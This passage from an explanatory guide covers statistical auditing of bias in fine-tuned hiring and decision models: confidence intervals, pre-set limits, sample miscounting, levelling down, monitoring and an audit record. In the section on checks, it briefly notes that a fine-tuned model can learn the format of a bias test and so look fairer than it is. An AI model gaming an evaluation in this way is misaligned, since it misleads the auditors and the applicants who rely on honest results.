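where *b* and *c* are the two counts and *N* is the number of pairs. This gives 0.24 ± 0.97 points. If the deployer had decided to tolerate a gap of no more than 1 point in either direction, the model has not met the limit, because a true gap of 1.1 points would fit the data well. Even the narrower 90% interval, from −0.57 to +1.05, goes past the limit.

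With large samples, it is also possible to mistake a statistically significant gap for an important one. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Gemma-4-31B had a statistically significant race gap, but the whole confidence interval lay within 1 point of zero.

Huang and Hooker recommend three verdicts. A model passes if the interval lies entirely inside the limits and fails if it lies entirely outside them. Anything else is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. The balanced version falls into this last category. Their planning formula, applied to paired answers, gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of a pass:

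*n* = *d* × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (limit − expected gap)².

Here *d* is the share of pairs that differ, 12.16%. If the true gap is 0.24 points, the deployer needs about 13,000 pairs (0.1216 × 6.18 / 0.0076²).

### Choosing the limit before the test

Someone who chooses the limit after seeing the interval can usually choose whether the result passes. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment, tested whether an AI tool's error rate changes how much applicants value safeguards such as a right of appeal. Under its limit of ±0.05, the changes for four of five safeguards were small enough to pass. Under a limit of ±0.03, two of those four would have failed, by 0.0004 and 0.0023.

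A limit is easiest to understand when the deployer converts it into a number of people. If 20,000 applicants a year come from Group B, a gap of 1 percentage point amounts to 200 interviews a year. A 1-point gap is also a much larger relative difference when few applicants are selected. Selection rates of 45% and 44% have a ratio of 0.98, while 5% and 4% have a ratio of 0.80, the traditional American warning level for hiring. Huang and Hooker require a model to meet both a difference limit and a ratio limit, which addresses this problem.

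A limit set in advance can still be too loose. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) assessed their own company's tool, which recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment or send the case to a person. They allowed error rates to differ by 5 percentage points between groups, although the rates themselves were only 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men across 7,166 cases that nurses had also reviewed. The tool passed comfortably on sex, age and income. They rightly called the result for race inconclusive, because only 920 cases included the patient's race.

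With error rates near 6%, a 5-point limit on the gap between groups allows one group's error rate to be almost twice another's. The measure also combined wrongful approvals with unnecessary referrals, so a gap in one could cancel out an opposite gap in the other. A deployer should set separate limits for errors that hurt people in different ways.

### When the sample is smaller than it looks

A confidence interval is reliable only if the independent cases behind it are counted correctly. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, found and corrected a counting mistake of this kind in an audit of six embedding models, the type of model used to match people with jobs. Yadav works for the recruitment company Randstad, but the audit used public biographies and none of the company's models.

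For each of 28 occupations, Yadav measured how similar the men's biographies were to the women's in a model's embeddings. A higher score was supposed to mean less bias. The first analysis compared every man's biography with every woman's, which produced up to 290 million comparisons in a single occupation. It treated these comparisons as independent, but they came from only 99,000 biographies, each used thousands of times. The test returned a *p*-value of almost zero for a difference of only 0.0046, while the six models' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.78.

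The corrected test compared two models using one score per occupation for each model, across 28 occupations. It ranked the 28 differences by size and checked whether they tended to go in one direction. Training the E5-Base model to judge whether two texts belong together lowered its score by 0.012, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.22). Knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to copy another model's outputs, lowered it by 0.177. The score fell for all 28 occupations, so the *p*-value was the smallest possible with that many.

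Even this result was unstable. When Yadav subtracted the average embedding from every embedding, or removed the directions in which they varied most, the apparent rise in bias changed and sometimes became a fall. Distillation may only have spread all the embeddings further apart, which would lower the similarity between any two biographies, including those of two men. A tiny *p*-value rules out chance, but it isn't evidence that the score measures bias.

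Yadav still concludes that distillation increases bias, partly because the distilled version of E5-Base preferred stereotyped sentences about professions on StereoSet. That preference remains significant after correcting for the 24 tests in the table. On race, however, the original model had a significant stereotyped preference and the distilled one did not, so I think the evidence is mixed.

 

Five training runs tested on the same 5,000 pairs do not give 25,000 independent results, just as pairs that share an advert are not independent of each other. A deployer can also run a null test, which applies the bias measure to two random halves of one group. Any difference between the halves comes from something other than bias.

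### Checks that catch a false success

The deployer first has to measure bias against groups that the tuning didn't target, because nobody can reliably predict whether it will get better or worse. Chand and colleagues tested prompts and model edits using a score that combines fairness with coherence. The score improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of cases, and it got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on other biases. Training on one type of bias can also reduce others. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) reports that preference training on gender examples alone worked about as well as training on every type of bias.

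Bias needs to be measured for combinations of groups as well as for race and sex separately. Tomar looked at cases where a method had narrowed a race or sex gap by at least 1 point. In 69.9% of them, a gap between combined groups, such as Black women and White men, had widened or the worst-off combination had lost accuracy. The same happened 55.0% of the time with ordinary models that differed only in their random seed. Reweighting and another method that changes the data had rates below 55.0%. Most of the excess over that baseline came from setting separate cut-offs for each group.

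Changing the test format can reverse how models rank on bias. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B was the most biased of three models on multiple-choice questions and the least biased when it answered freely, although the scoring may have missed some bias in the free answers. Kondapally and colleagues likewise got different dialect results from single and side-by-side ratings. Testing in more than one format is more important after fine-tuning, because a model can learn the format of a test. *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?* (2025) describes a direct way to check for this, which is to train a model to pick the anti-stereotyped option in one multiple-choice test and then see whether the behaviour carries over to another test and to long answers.

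Test inputs should be as messy as real ones, because Karvonen and Marks found that realistic company details can bring a gap back. Removing names is not enough to rule out bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still contained subtle social and cultural cues, and found differences between groups both when models compared candidates directly and when they scored and shortlisted them. Asking the models for reasons raised the average difference slightly, from about 0.064 to 0.072.

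Finally, the deployer should run all four versions on real past cases with trustworthy labels and compare true and false positive rates for each group, because a paired audit would show no gap even if a model invited nobody.

### When the gap closes because one group loses

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes "levelling down", in which a method makes a better-off group worse off in a way that helps no one else. Its example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than White ones. The numbers below are invented.

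| Version | Cases found, White patients | Cases found, Black patients | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| Tuned version 1 | 72% | 70% | 2 |
| Tuned version 2 | 90% | 82% | 8 |

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum rate for every group instead of looking only at the gap. With a minimum of 80%, only version 2 passes. Choosing by the gap alone would favor version 1, which finds no more cancers in Black patients and misses 18 more in every 100 White patients who have the disease.

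They explain that levelling down follows from trying to equalise groups with the least loss of accuracy. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy least, and both groups have some of these decisions. Changing them in favour of the worse-off group and against the better-off group closes the gap faster than helping the worse-off group alone.

More often, one group gains while another loses. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight bias corrections on conventional classifiers that predict income, credit, reoffending and similar outcomes. Reweighting raised the disadvantaged group's average true positive rate from 60.5% to 66.1% and lowered the advantaged group's from 70.4% to 64.6%. FairSMOTE, which balances groups and labels and removes labels flagged as biased, raised the disadvantaged group's rate more, to 68.7%, and lowered the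 advantaged group's less, to 66.9%.

Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on what the product distributes. If an employer has 50 interview slots, a fairer ranking has to move somebody out, but a clinic doesn't have to miss more cancers in one group to detect more in another. A drop in false positives for a group that the old model favoured is a correction, whereas a drop in true positives means that the new model rejects more qualified people.

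Levelling down can happen even when a live product meets its official target. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers adverts. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the agreed measure but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities. The deployer should therefore report every group's rates before and after training, along with the total number of people who get the favourable outcome.

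### After release

Monitoring needs two kinds of evidence. The first is the model's answers to a fixed set of counterfactual pairs, which the deployer sends to the live product every month. The second is a record of real decisions, with the date, the model and prompt versions, the model's answer, the final human decision and, where the law allows, the person's group. If the gap between groups changes on the fixed pairs, the model or the prompt has probably changed. If it changes only in real decisions, the cause is more likely a different mix of applicants or a change in how staff use the recommendations.

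In real decisions, only large gaps between groups show up quickly. When a tool invites about half of applicants, detecting a 3-percentage-point difference in selection rates takes roughly 4,400 people per group. Errors are even harder to monitor, because an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Having people review a random sample of rejections, without seeing the model's answer, gives at least an estimate of how many were wrong.

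Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 12 independent checks have a 46% chance of producing at least one. A sensible rule is to set a trigger in advance and, when it is met, run a new paired audit rather than retraining immediately.

A change to the prompt is a reason to test again, even if the weights stay the same. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found that three open-weight models' internal estimates of a user's expertise varied with gender and race, even though the reading level of their answers mostly did not. Artificially shifting that estimate changed the share of candidates the models would hire. A new prompt could make the model rely more on this hidden difference, though the difference may never affect a real decision.

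When the supplier retires the base model, as OpenAI is doing in January 2027, the deployer has to repeat the whole process, starting with the first audit. LoRA matrices trained for one model can't be reused on a different one. The balanced examples can be, but their proportions may now be wrong, because the replacement could be biased in the opposite direction. The deployer should test all four versions of the new model on the old test cases, for comparison, and on new ones that played no part in earlier choices. If no version passes in time, the deployer needs a fallback, such as human screening.

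### A one-page record

Tomar proposes nine items that a fairness audit should disclose, including the methods it considered, the variation between reruns, the missing group labels and the results for the worst-off combination of groups. Most take little work because the auditor already has the numbers. The record below adapts this list to the invented screening tool. A reviewer can recalculate the main result from three counts and check the rest against the saved answers.

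| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Interview screening; base model, tuned weights and prompt identified by version and checksum |
| Standard, dated before testing | Race and sex gaps within ±1 point (90% interval); true positive rate of at least 80% in every group |
| Versions compared | Untouched, better prompt, unbalanced tuning, balanced tuning; five training runs of each tuned version |
| Test cases | 5,000 pairs, one advert each, none used in training |
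| Race gap, in the order above | 3.2, 2.6, 1.4 and 0.24 points |
| Chosen version | 310 and 298 differing pairs; 90% interval −0.57 to +1.05 |
| Range across its five runs | −0.3 to +0.8 points |
| True positive rate, before and after | Group A 84% and 85%; Group B 77% and 83% |
| False positive rate, before and after | Group A 12% and 11%; Group B 9% and 11% |
| Worst-off combination | Women in Group B: true positive rate 81%, from 140 qualified applicants; too few to confirm the minimum |
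| Second format | Ranking in both orders; no change in the direction of the gap |
| Missing labels | 22% of past applicants gave no ethnicity |
| Verdict | Insufficient information; do not deploy |
| Next step | New audit with 13,000 pairs and more past applications from women in Group B |
| After release | Monthly fixed pairs; new audit if the gap exceeds 1.5 points or the model or prompt changes; named person responsible |
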